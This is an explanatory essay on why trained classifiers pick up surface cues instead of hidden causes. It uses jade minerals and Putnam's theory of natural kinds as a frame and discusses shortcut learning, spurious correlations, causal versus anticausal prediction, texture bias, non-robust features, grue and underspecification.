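# Surface cues and hidden causes in the categories learned by classifiers

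## Jade, look-alikes and what a trained classifier learns

A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to categories, such as a spam filter or a program that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays. People supply examples labelled with the right answers, and a training procedure searches for a rule that reproduces those answers. Usually many rules would work, because several properties of the examples occur together with the right answer. For example, cows in photographs tend to stand on grass, so a rule about grass and a rule about cows agree on most pictures of cows.

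Some of those properties are surface cues, which accompany a category in the data but do not make a thing a member of it. The members' observable features often have a hidden cause, the underlying structure or process that produces them. As long as the cue and the cause occur together, it is hard to tell which one a classifier sorts by. Philosophers of language found much the same problem with ordinary words. One of their stock examples is jade, one name for two minerals that look alike but differ in composition.

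### One name, two minerals

In the sixteenth century, Spanish conquistadors learned of a stone that people in Mesoamerica wore as an amulet against colic. The Spanish called it *piedra de la yjada*, stone of the loin. According to *"Jade" By Any Other Name*, from the American Museum of Natural History, a misprint in the French translation produced *pierre le jade*. By the mid-seventeenth century, the American sources had disappeared. Europeans forgot the material but kept the name, and applied it to carvings arriving from China. In 1780 the geologist A. G. Werner described the Chinese carving stone and named it nephrite, after the Latin version of the Spanish phrase.

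At this stage, people identified jade by its appearance and physical properties, not by what it was made of. In *Analyse du jade*, written early in the nineteenth century, the chemist Théodore de Saussure listed its marks as a greasy, oily appearance, a colour between wax white and leek green, a dull and scaly fracture, extreme toughness, enough hardness to scratch rock crystal, and a density above that of feldspar.

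The French chemist Alexis Damour analysed nephrite in 1846 and found that it belongs to the amphiboles, a group of silicate minerals. The gemmological article *Chinese Jade • Guangzhou Jade Market Puzzle* calls this the first chemical analysis of nephrite, which seems to conflict with the title of Saussure's paper. In 1860 British and French armies sacked the Summer Palace in Beijing, and many of the jades they took reached Europe. Damour analysed jade again, found that the intensely green stone differed chemically from nephrite, and named it jadeite. The subtitle of his 1863 paper, *Notice et analyse sur le jade vert*, assigns jadeite to the wernerites, a family in which mineralogists no longer place it. He had correctly distinguished the two minerals but misclassified jadeite. According to AMNH, he found in 1881 that Burmese jadeite and the old Mesoamerican stone are the same mineral. The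 name was therefore first given to jadeite, although the Chinese stone that Werner described under it was nephrite.

| | Nephrite | Jadeite |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Ca₂(Mg,Fe)₅Si₈O₂₂(OH)₂ | NaAlSi₂O₆ |
| Mineral group | calcium amphibole | sodium pyroxene |
| Specific gravity | about 2.9 to 3.1 | 3.24 to 3.43 |
| Mohs hardness | 6 to 6.5 | 6 to 7 |
| Texture | matted fibres, silky | interlocking crystals, blocky |
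| Frequent colours | white, light to dark green | white, apple green to emerald green |

Specific gravity, or density relative to water, is the useful row because the ranges for nephrite and jadeite don't overlap, as they do for hardness and colour. Published values vary a little, but the gap remains in *Understanding Chinese jade in a world context* (Barnes, 2018), which gives 2.9 to 3.01 for nephrite and 3.3 to 3.6 for jadeitite, the rock that consists mainly of jadeite.

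Sorting by eye works less well. Barnes describes a study in which Wen Guang and Jing Zhichun analysed 268 objects that reports on Chinese Neolithic sites had listed as jade. They found that 204 (76 per cent) were nephrite and the other 64 were made of 21 different rocks and minerals. Wen and Jing insisted that precise identification requires the stone's chemical composition and microstructure. But the 64 were not necessarily all mistakes, because the reports used the Chinese word *yù*. In *Broken Bangle*, Liu, Hughes and colleagues (2025) point out that *yù* also covers agate, turquoise, lapis lazuli and many other carving stones, whereas Western "jade" generally means a gem rock made mainly of pyroxene or amphibole.

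### What fixes the extension of a name

The extension of a word is the set of things it applies to. On the traditional view, as Cohen (2008) explains it for students in *Putnam*, knowing a word's meaning is a psychological state, and the meaning determines the extension. In one common version, the speaker has a description in mind, and the word applies to whatever fits it. "Jade" would then apply to any stone that fits Saussure's list.

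The American philosopher Hilary Putnam rejected this for the names of natural kinds such as gold, water or tigers, whose members seem to belong together whatever people call them. His alternative starts from samples. *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same* (Hacking, 2007) quotes a summary in which "water" is "stuff that bears a certain similarity relation to the water around here". Two liquids stand in that relation if they agree in important physical properties. For Putnam, these are normally structural properties, such as what the stuff is ultimately made of and how the arrangement of its parts produces its superficial characteristics. When Archimedes called something gold, he was claiming that it had the same hidden structure as any normal piece of local gold, though he did not know what that structure was.

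Putnam held that part of a word's meaning is a stereotype, the common and possibly mistaken beliefs that go with the name. The stereotype of gold (yellow, shiny, heavy) helps people find gold but does not determine what counts as gold.

On this account, a rule based on appearance can admit things that don't belong to a category and exclude things that do. Pyrite, or fool's gold, is yellow and metallic, but it is iron sulphide, and it was outside the extension of "gold" even when nobody could have shown the difference. Similarly, serpentine is a green stone that dealers sometimes sell as jade, but it is a different mineral. The most prized Chinese nephrite, which the trade calls "mutton fat", is milky white. Someone who had seen only green jade might well reject a white pebble of it, even though its composition makes it nephrite.

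Jade is a mixed category, with two hidden structures behind one set of appearances, which makes it awkward for Putnam's account. On that account, a name applies to the local samples and to whatever shares their structure. If the samples are the Mesoamerican amulets that gave the stone its name, "jade" means jadeite and excludes nearly all the ancient carvings of China. Taking those carvings as the samples instead would make it mean nephrite and exclude the amulets. But speakers went on calling both minerals jade. In *Do we need two notions of natural kind* (2018), Françoise Longy writes that "jade" showed all the features of a natural-kind term until the 1860s and now applies indistinctly to two chemical kinds. Philosophers still dispute what that history proves, and Putnam, who used jade as an example himself, allowed that which properties are important depends on people's interests.

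### How a classifier gets its category

A classifier's input is a list of numbers. A colour photograph 224 pixels on each side, with three colour values per pixel, gives a list of 150,528 numbers. Each training example pairs an input, $x$, with a label, $y$, which is the answer somebody has recorded for it, such as "jadeite" or "nephrite". The program computes features from the input and uses them to choose a label. A feature can be as simple as the average greenness of the picture. In a neural network, a program built from layers of simple adjustable computations, training shapes both the features and how they are combined.

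Suppose there are only two features, greenness and density, and every stone is a point on a chart with greenness along the bottom and density up the side. The classifier's rule divides the chart into a jadeite region and a nephrite region, and the line between them is the decision boundary. The classification depends only on greenness if the line is vertical, only on density if it is horizontal, and on both if it is slanted. With 150,528 numbers instead of two, the boundary is impossible to draw, but it still separates the two regions.

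Training chooses the boundary. The standard method is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the rule with the lowest average error on the pooled training examples:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_{\theta}(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the rule with adjustable settings $\theta$, $n$ is the number of training examples, and the loss $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the rule's output departs from the recorded label. Every example counts equally. No term in the formula represents why a label is right or who assigned it. If the labels had come from excavation reports like those Wen and Jing checked, ERM would have fitted the archaeologists' use of "jade", which included agate.

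A rule can score well on its training examples by memorizing them, so developers set some examples aside before training and measure the error on those, which is called a held-out test. Developers usually split one collection at random, so the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, with the same mix of stones, photographers and lighting. A good score is therefore evidence about further stones gathered in the same way, but poor evidence about stones gathered differently, since any cue that accompanied the label in the training examples also accompanies it in the held-out ones. An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ systematically from the training data, such as stones from another region or another kind of seller. If the cue no longer accompanies the label there, a rule that relied on it loses accuracy.

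Once training stops, the boundary assigns a category to every possible input, including inputs that nobody has yet produced, so it completely fixes the extension of the classifier's category. This makes the classifier different from Putnam's speakers. Archimedes could be wrong about whether a crown was gold, because the structure of the samples determined what his word applied to, and later chemistry could correct him. A classifier with a fixed boundary has no such standard of its own. Any input on the jadeite side belongs to its category, and the verdict is an error only by the standard of the people who wanted jadeite. If they wanted something else, the same boundary could be correct. A rule that puts both minerals together is useless for picking out jadeite but works perfectly well for picking out jade. The classifier also sorts stones only through their inputs, so two stones that yield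 the same photograph must get the same verdict.

### Photographs and a density reading

Suppose a classifier is trained to tell jadeite from nephrite using photographs from an expensive auction house's catalogues, with reliable labels from a laboratory. Liu and colleagues note that emerald green fetches the highest price in jadeite, while white fetches the highest price in Chinese nephrite. An auction house that selects for value will therefore tend to stock green jadeite and white nephrite, so colour will correlate with mineral largely because of the market. In an example with invented numbers, the catalogues show 500 stones of each mineral, of which 475 jadeites are green and 25 white, while 475 nephrites are white and 25 green.

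Sorting by colour classifies 950 of the 1,000 stones correctly. If colour is the only relevant information in the photographs, no rule can do better on this collection, because the remaining 50 stones look exactly like members of the other class. Real photographs may contain a bit more information, since polished nephrite has an oilier lustre than jadeite and a close-up might show its fibrous texture. They contain almost no information about density, because a photograph does not show a stone's weight and gives only a rough idea of its volume.

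If each input also includes a density reading, a boundary at a specific gravity of 3.17 sorts all 1,000 stones correctly. Specific gravity is easy to measure by weighing the stone in air and again while it hangs in water, then dividing the first weight by the difference. A 20-gram stone weighs about 13.2 grams in water if its specific gravity is 2.95, and about 14.0 grams if it is 3.33. Density is still only evidence of the hidden cause, because it is an effect of composition and structure, and a third mineral of the same density would pass the test.

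Once the input includes the density reading, it carries evidence of the hidden cause, but whether training produces a rule that uses the reading depends on the data. In the collection as described, ERM favours the density rule, which makes no errors, over the colour rule, which makes 50. If the 50 exceptional stones are removed, both rules fit the training set perfectly, as do any number of mixtures of the two, and held-out stones from the same catalogues cannot distinguish them either. ERM then gives no reason to choose among them, and the outcome depends on whatever else in the training procedure favours one rule over another. If training produces the colour rule, the classifier has learned what researchers call a shortcut, and it will misclassify every stone in a tray of white jadeite and green New Zealand nephrite.

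A classifier can learn to rely on colour even without a tie between colour and density. Suppose the 50 exceptions are put back, and many of the stones sit in metal mounts, which spoil the weighing, so that the density reading falls on the wrong side of 3.17 for one stone in ten, regardless of colour. When a green stone gives a nephrite reading, the odds are still about two to one that it is jadeite (0.95 × 0.10 against 0.05 × 0.90). The rule with the lowest expected error therefore classifies every stone by colour, whatever its density reading. This rule is right for 95 per cent of new stones from the same catalogues, but only 50 per cent of stones in a collection where half of each mineral is green. A rule that used only the faulty density reading would be right for 90 per cent of that collection.

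## Shortcuts, spurious correlations and causal features defined

A rule that sorts jade by colour can do well on every held-out stone from the auction catalogues and still fail on another dealer's tray. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave such rules a place in a taxonomy with four levels, each of which is a subset of the level before:

1. All possible decision rules, including useless ones.
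2. Rules that give the right answers on the training examples. Some of them overfit, meaning that they fail on new examples from the same distribution.
3. Rules that also work on held-out examples from the same distribution.
4. The intended solution, which keeps working on out-of-distribution tests.

A shortcut is a solution that works on held-out test data but fails on out-of-distribution data. The intended solution works on both because it uses the intended feature, which is the one the task's designers want the classifier to use to decide the category.

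Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with simple images that each show a star or a moon. In the training images, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. Answering "star" whenever there is a white pixel doesn't work, because both shapes contain white pixels. At least three rules pass the held-out test: sorting by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and by location. Most people would sort by shape, but the plain three-layer network they trained on these images learned location. When they moved the stars and moons to other places, its accuracy fell to chance. This shortcut combines the object's height in the image with its side, since neither predicts the label alone.

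An out-of-distribution test exposes a shortcut only if it breaks the correlation between the shortcut's cue and the label. Randomizing the size of the objects would catch a rule that counts pixels, but not a rule that uses location, as long as the stars and moons stayed in their usual corners. Whether a rule is a shortcut therefore depends on the range of circumstances considered. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that no rule can generalize to every possible distribution, because any correlation breaks under some distribution, and that researchers rarely specify which distributions they have in mind. Whether a rule is a shortcut also depends on what the classifier is intended to do, as does whether an output is an error.

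### What makes a correlation spurious

A shortcut is a rule, whereas a spurious correlation is a link in the data that such a rule can use. A data set may contain many spurious correlations that a particular classifier does not use. Researchers disagree about what makes a correlation spurious, and some correlations are spurious under one definition but not another.

In statistics, a correlation between two variables is spurious if neither causes the other and it arises by chance or because a third variable (a confounder) affects both. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so bright nights predict large tides, although lighting up a harbour would not change its tides. This correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is reliable, and a classifier that used it to predict tides might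 do reasonably well.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, 2024) gives a different definition, under which a correlation between the label and an input feature is spurious if the feature is irrelevant to solving the task as intended. The running example is a set of photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, in which waterbirds mostly appear against water. If the task is to classify a bird by its body, the background is spurious. If the task were to classify the same photographs by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's body would be spurious.

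Steinmann also distinguishes two sources of such correlations. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so the correlation between waterbirds and water comes from the world. If a photographer's signature appeared only on the waterbird pictures, that correlation would come from the sampling. The link between colour and mineral in the auction catalogues comes largely from the sampling.

From here on, a correlation counts as spurious if it is unstable, meaning that it is not expected to hold when circumstances change. Bell and Wang attribute a version of this definition to Arjovsky and colleagues (2019). Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, similarly explain that features are called spurious because they tend to change when real-world data shift. However, their formal definition also calls the spurious attribute "non-predictive" of the label. Steinmann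 objects that the strength of a correlation should not decide whether it is spurious, which seems right. With the 50 exceptional stones removed from the jade catalogues, colour predicted the mineral perfectly, but the correlation was just as unstable as before.

A relevant feature can also be unstable. A density reading is relevant to telling jadeite from nephrite, but metal mounts can distort it, so its link with the mineral will be weaker in a jewellery shop than in a quarry. Instability is what matters for predicting a classifier's errors, though we need relevance to define what counts as an error.

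Hardly any machine-learning papers use the statistical definition. Bell and Wang classified 287 papers by how they explain what is wrong with a spurious correlation, allowing several explanations per paper. Of these, 126 (44 per cent) cite failure to generalize, 104 (36 per cent) irrelevance, 80 (28 per cent) harm, and 53 (18 per cent) a difference from how people do the task. Only 12 (4 per cent) cite causation.

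### Cows, camels and the worst group

The standard illustration of a spurious correlation is a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Photos usually show cows on pasture and camels in the desert, so the background predicts the animal. Geirhos and colleagues report that neural networks have failed to recognize a cow on a beach, and that one might describe a green hillside with no animals as a "herd of grazing sheep".

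Suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs, divided as in the table below (the numbers are invented). One rule uses only the background and labels photographs with grass "cow" and those with sand "camel". Another uses only the animal and is wrong one time in ten, whatever the background, because some animals are far away or partly hidden.

| Group | Photographs | Background rule | Animal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
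| Cow on grass | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Cow on sand | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Camel on sand | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Camel on grass | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| All photographs | 1,000 | 95% | 90% |

The background rule has the better average, although it gets every cow on sand and every camel on grass wrong. Averages hide this because the two groups on which it fails make up only 5 per cent of the collection. Worst-group accuracy makes the failure visible. Each group $g$ is a combination of a label and a surface cue, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in whichever group the classifier $f$ does worst:

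$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\; P\big(f(x) = y \mid g\big)$$

The background rule scores 0 per cent on this measure and the animal rule 90 per cent, which reverses their order.

Average accuracy also depends on how common the unusual photographs are. If a share $q$ of all photographs show an animal on the "wrong" background, the background rule has an accuracy of $1 - q$, while the animal rule stays at 90 per cent. The background rule is therefore more accurate on average when $q$ is below 10 per cent and less accurate when $q$ is above 10 per cent. Worst-group accuracy doesn't change with $q$, as long as every group contains some photographs and the classifier stays the same.

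The measure has two practical weaknesses. Somebody has to know the surface cue and record it for each test photograph, because the minimum is taken only over groups that someone has identified. Estimates for small groups are also noisy. In a group of 25 photographs, one extra mistake lowers the measured accuracy by four percentage points, and if the true accuracy is 90 per cent, the standard error of the estimate is six points.

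### Which way the causes run

"Causal feature" suggests a feature that causes the label. Sometimes it does, but in many classification tasks the category causes the features. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, worked out why the difference matters. They consider a cause $C$ and an effect $E$, where some mechanism $\varphi$ turns the cause, together with independent noise $N_E$, into the effect:

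$$E = \varphi(C, N_E)$$

They assume that the mechanism, which fixes the probabilities $P(E \mid C)$ of the effect given the cause, carries no information about how common each value of the cause is. So if some values of the cause become more or less common, there is no reason to expect the mechanism to change.

In causal prediction, the input is the cause and the label is the effect. One example is predicting how a cell will splice a genetic message from the genomic sequence. The sequences differ between species, but the basic splicing machinery may well be stable, so $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of the label given the input, should carry over between species. A fitted rule can still need adjusting, because with limited data, training may favour a simple rule that fits the common inputs well and the rare ones badly, and the rare ones may be common elsewhere.

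In anticausal prediction, the label is the cause and the input is the effect. Schölkopf and colleagues use handwritten digits as an example: a person intends to write a 7, the intention produces a movement of the hand, and the movement produces the image. A disease that leaves marks on a scan has the same structure. The stable quantity is now $P(x \mid y)$, which describes how often each category produces each kind of input. A classifier needs $P(y \mid x)$, and Bayes' rule shows that this also depends on how common the categories are:

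$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,P(y)}{\sum_{y'} P(x \mid y')\,P(y')}$$

Suppose a disease leaves a mark on the scans of 90 per cent of the people who have it, and a similar mark appears on the scans of 10 per cent of the people who don't. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease, a patient with the mark has the disease with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90 per cent. In a screening programme where 5 per cent have it, the probability is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32 per cent. A classifier that uses only the mark is therefore most accurate in the clinic if it diagnoses everyone with the mark, and in the screening programme if it diagnoses nobody.

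So even a genuine symptom can have an unstable link with the label. But the disease produces the mark on the scan equally often in both places, so anyone who knows the new prevalence can correct the classifier with Bayes' rule. Knowing how many cows there are isn't enough to correct for grass, because the share of cows that stand on grass varies from place to place. In anticausal tasks, it therefore makes sense to call a correlation spurious when $P(\text{feature} \mid \text{label})$ is unstable, and not merely when the prevalence of the label changes. Invariant risk minimization, a training method, is based on the stricter condition that the same final rule be optimal in every environment, and the mark doesn't meet that condition.

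"Hidden cause" also means slightly different things depending on the task. In anticausal tasks, the hidden cause is the category itself, such as a disease, a writer's intention, or the composition that makes a stone jadeite, and the useful features are its effects. In causal tasks, the hidden cause is the process that produces the outcome, such as splicing, and the useful features are the inputs that affect this process.

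In a causal task, changing a causal feature therefore changes the label, which distinguishes causes from mere predictors. Schölkopf and colleagues mention that the number of storks helps predict the human birth rate, but we shouldn't expect adding storks to increase it. In an anticausal task, changing a feature doesn't change the label, even when the feature predicts it very well. For example, erasing the mark from the scan doesn't cure the patient, and dyeing nephrite green doesn't turn it into jadeite.

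The causal direction can also depend on where the labels come from. If a laboratory identifies a stone by its chemistry, the stone's composition causes both the label and the photograph. If an archaeologist instead writes "jade" in a report after looking at the stone, its appearance causes the label. Appearance is then a causal feature, and a classifier trained on the archaeologist's labels may predict them well from appearance alone.

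### Texture belongs to the animal

Grass is easy to dismiss as a cue for cows because it isn't part of the animal, whereas an elephant's wrinkled skin comes from the same biology that makes it an elephant. The skin is relevant under the definitions above and is a genuine effect of the hidden cause, but a classifier that relies on skin alone can still make strange mistakes.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) reported an influential experiment on whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) classify images by shape or texture. CNNs apply the same small filters all over an image, and the ones tested had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The experiment used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images whose shape and texture conflicted. For an image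 with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, ResNet-50, a standard CNN, gave probabilities of 63.9 per cent for Indian elephant, 26.4 per cent for indri (a kind of lemur) and 9.6 per cent for black swan, leaving almost nothing for cat. People mostly classified the images by shape.

The full test has 1,280 such images in 16 categories. Its summary score, called shape bias, is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

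where $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture. Geirhos and Michaelis concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet are strongly biased towards texture. They also trained the same ResNet-50 design on a stylized version of ImageNet, and it learned to rely on shape instead. The preference therefore couldn't have been fixed by the network's design alone.

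Geirhos and colleagues later explained why texture can be a shortcut even though it belongs to the object. Training a classifier to tell categories apart rewards any feature that is enough to separate them in the data, so the classifier can end up equating one attribute with the whole category. On this view, the fault lies in the rule, which ignores everything else about the object, rather than in the feature. A rule based only on shape could fail in the same way, since a porcelain cat has the shape of a cat but isn't one. Shape and texture are both effects of what makes something a cat, and either can occur in something that isn't a cat.

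Later work disputes whether the experiment measured a bias towards texture at all. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to its design:

- The "texture" in the images also carried colour and pieces of local shape, such as contours.
- Style transfer painted the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture took up more of the image than the shape did.
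- The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

The second objection has independent support. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing background texture raises a network's shape-bias score, even though the shape information is unchanged.

Burgert and colleagues suppressed cues instead of putting them in conflict. They took 800 ordinary photographs in 16 categories, weakened one kind of information at a time, and measured how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a coarse grid for global shape and a finer one for local shape. They weakened texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images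 to greyscale. Twenty people took part, and saw each image for a fifth of a second.

| Accuracy kept after weakening | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global shape | 97% | 83% | 94% |
| Local shape | 76% | 28% | 62% |
| Texture | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| Colour | 100% | 92% | 95% |

They concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training reduces this reliance a lot. But the manipulations behind the table's comparison of shape and texture were not equally strong. By the study's own measures, the smoothing filter left about 52 per cent of the texture, while the fine shuffle left about 18 per cent of the shape, and this difference must explain some of the gap between 80 and 28 per cent. It is safer to compare people and networks under the same manipulation, where the basic ResNet-50 did worse than people in every row. Smoothing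 away texture reduced its accuracy by 20 per cent and people's by 2 per cent, which is compatible with some extra reliance on texture. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that suppression is only partial and that shuffling and smoothing can introduce distortions of their own.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that the shape-bias score is a ratio, so it doesn't show how well a network uses either cue. A network that recognizes 8 per cent of the shapes and 2 per cent of the textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80 and 20 per cent. Many of the original images are also hard to recognize. When Kim and colleagues let CNNs choose from all the ImageNet categories instead of a short list, the answers matched the shape for only 4 per cent of the images and the texture for 21 per cent. People agreed far less about the textures than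 about the shapes (Fleiss' kappa was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape, where 1 is perfect agreement). They may therefore have preferred shape partly because they couldn't tell what the textures were.

The cat with elephant skin still shows that a network can classify an image by its surface pattern when people would go by its outline. But the claim that CNNs are inherently biased towards texture now looks much weaker, and the evidence better fits a reliance on local detail, whether texture or small pieces of shape. Using local detail can also be appropriate. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended on texture more than those trained on everyday photographs, and suggest that this is because categories such as fields and residential areas are themselves texture-like patterns.

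### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Networks also use features that, unlike texture, people cannot see. Researchers discovered these through adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a classifier go wrong. In the best-known case, an imperceptible change to a photograph of a panda made a network label it a gibbon. An image altered to mislead one network often makes other networks, trained on different data, give the same wrong label. This is hard to explain if each network has fitted random noise in its own training data, as many researchers had assumed.

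In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues tested a different explanation, in a paper called *Adversarial examples are not bugs, they are features*. The philosopher Cameron Buckner describes the experiments in his work on the subject, which includes Buckner (2020), *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. The main experiment had four steps:

1. Train a network on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.
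2. Alter photographs slightly so that this network misclassifies them. A picture of a dog might now get the label "cat".
3. Train a second network only on the altered photographs, with the seemingly wrong labels.
4. Test the second network on ordinary photographs that played no part in the earlier steps.

The second network reliably gave the correct labels, although every label in its training set looked wrong to people. What it learned about cats must have come from the alterations, which people can't see, and it carried over to real cats. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features. They predict the label in natural images, but a tiny change to the image can reverse them.

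In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set designed to be free of non-robust features. Networks trained on it were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs, as one would expect if non-robust features carry real information about the label.

Buckner recounts Eric Wallace's objection that the main experiment was a special case of distillation, in which one network's knowledge passes to another. The wrong labels came from a network that had learned from correct ones, so the second network wasn't really learning from scratch. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this description but replied that only non-robust features could have carried the knowledge. Their reply seems sufficient to support their central claim that such features are predictive, but it leaves open what the features are.

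Buckner argues that the debate overlooked artefacts, which are systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between the world and the instrument or method used to process it. An artefact is neither random noise nor a property of the object. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, gives useful information about where the light source is, but nothing in the scene has the flare's shape. Buckner's own example is a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees regularly gave him a visual migraine as he cycled past. The migraine's shimmering pattern predicted that forest perfectly but wasn't part of it.

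Artefacts can be good evidence once people understand where they come from. The Doppler effect can mislead a naive listener about the pitch of a train's horn, but weather forecasters use it to estimate the speed of approaching weather. Relying on an artefact without knowing its origin is dangerous because it may stop predicting the label when the processing changes.

However, the fact that people cannot see a pattern is no evidence that it is an artefact. Many birds have four types of colour receptor, where most people have three, and they can see real contrasts in plumage that looks bland to us. Buckner therefore leaves open which non-robust features are artefacts, and connects the question to Nelson Goodman's riddle about which regularities we may project onto new cases.

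Buckner suggests several ways to investigate. One is to train networks of many different designs on the same data, since a feature that turns up in all of them is less likely to be an artefact of any one. Adversarial examples transfer between networks, which is some evidence of this kind, although networks with similar components could share an artefact. Another is to intervene on a feature and see whether the category changes. Medication might stop the migraine pattern, for example, but it wouldn't change the forest. Strictly requiring features to pass this test would reject too much, because in an anticausal task no intervention on a feature changes the category, so a true symptom would fail along with the migraine pattern. Buckner allows that requiring causal control may be too strong. A fairer test in such tasks is to change the camera or the processing, but not the object, and see whether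 the feature remains.

Whether a feature is a surface cue thus doesn't depend on whether people can see it. The grass behind a cow and the metal token that identifies the hospital on some chest X-rays are both visible surface cues. The cow's shape is just as visible, but it is an effect of what makes the animal a cow. Among features people can't see, a stone's density depends on its composition, while a faint high-frequency pattern in a set of photographs may come only from how somebody took or stored them. A classifier that uses a strange-looking feature therefore hasn't necessarily learned the wrong thing, and a feature that looks sensible, such as grass near a cow, may still be a surface cue.

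## Why training settles on the surface cue

Without their 50 exceptional stones, the jade catalogues fit a colour rule and a density rule equally well, but training returns only one rule. A short argument shows that the examples can't be what selects it:

1. At least two rules give the right answer on every training example but disagree about some other inputs.
2. Training scores a rule only by its answers on the training examples.
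3. The two rules therefore get the same score.
4. Training returns one of them anyway.
5. So something other than the examples selects the rule.

Philosophers say in such cases that the evidence underdetermines the theory. Machine-learning researchers use the term "inductive bias" for a tendency to arrive at some rules rather than others that fit the data equally well. The term is neutral, since any procedure needs such a tendency to classify a stone outside the training set. The bias comes from the network's design, the way the input represents a stone as numbers, the loss, and the algorithm that adjusts the settings. The random settings from which training usually starts also affect which rule it reaches. Developers often add a penalty to the score, for example on large settings, which makes the second premise slightly inaccurate. The penalty is also part of the bias, because it doesn't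 come from the examples.

The argument doesn't establish which rule a network will learn. It would hold equally well for a network that always learned the density rule. To explain why shortcuts are so common, we also need to know which rules real training procedures are biased towards.

### Green, grue and the choice of vocabulary

Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" centres on the same difficulty. As Buckner presents it, "grue" means green before some time $t$ or blue after it. Every green emerald examined before $t$ is therefore also grue. The observations fit "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two generalizations imply different colours after $t$. Goodman used the term "projectible" for predicates like "green" that we may extend to new cases, but the term doesn't explain what distinguishes them from predicates like "grue".

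Goodman argued that whether a definition mentions a time depends on the starting vocabulary. This was his answer to the objection that "grue" is contrived because its definition mentions one. If "bleen" means blue before $t$ and green after it, then someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" can define "green" as grue before $t$ and bleen afterwards, so for them the definition of "green" mentions a time. Goodman concluded that we favour "green" only because it is entrenched in our practices. W. V. Quine tried to improve on this with an evolutionary explanation, that we find green things similar because noticing them helped our ancestors survive. Buckner points out that Quine's defence is only pragmatic and doesn't show that predicates which seem unnatural to us fail to project.

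A neural network didn't evolve by natural selection, so Quine's reassurance doesn't apply to it. Its design and input format, like a vocabulary, determine which features are simple. If the input is a list of colour values for pixels, computing the average greenness of a picture takes a short calculation, while finding the outline of a cow takes a long one. With a different input format, the order might be reversed. The riddle is also more practical here than it is for emeralds, because white jadeite exists, whereas nobody seriously expects emeralds to turn blue.

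### Many predictors with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) made this problem measurable in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data, even with the model design and training data fixed. If these predictors behave differently on other kinds of data, their held-out scores don't show which ones will do well there.

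They distinguish this from structural failure, in which the most accurate rule for the training distribution has to use the surface cue. One of their examples is a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things the image didn't show, in which case the ink carried extra information and ignoring it would have reduced accuracy. The jade in metal mounts was also a structural failure, because the faulty density readings made colour the better guide. Two identically trained predictors should behave the same way if the failure is structural, but differently if it comes from underspecification.

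Their simplest demonstration has no neural network in it. In a standard model of an epidemic, the number of infections at first grows exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average time a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. For example, $\beta = 1.3$ per day with $D = 1$ day gives a growth rate of 0.3, and so does $\beta = 0.4$ with $D = 10$ days. But the model's equations imply that about 3 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case, and about 40 per cent in the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent and found that the forecast depended on the value of $D$ at which the fitting started. (A similar ambiguity affects attempts to recover latent variables from data.)

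A second demonstration used real genetic data. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the effects of many genetic variants, and many variants are so closely correlated that it is hard to tell a causal variant from its neighbours. Analysts usually group correlated variants into clusters and keep one from each. D'Amour and colleagues used a mostly British sample to build 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each with a different selection of variants from the clusters. The scores did about equally well on held-out British data but varied far more on people outside that group. A score's accuracy on the British data was only weakly related to its accuracy on other people (rank correlation 0.135), so picking the best British score would have done little to improve predictions for them.

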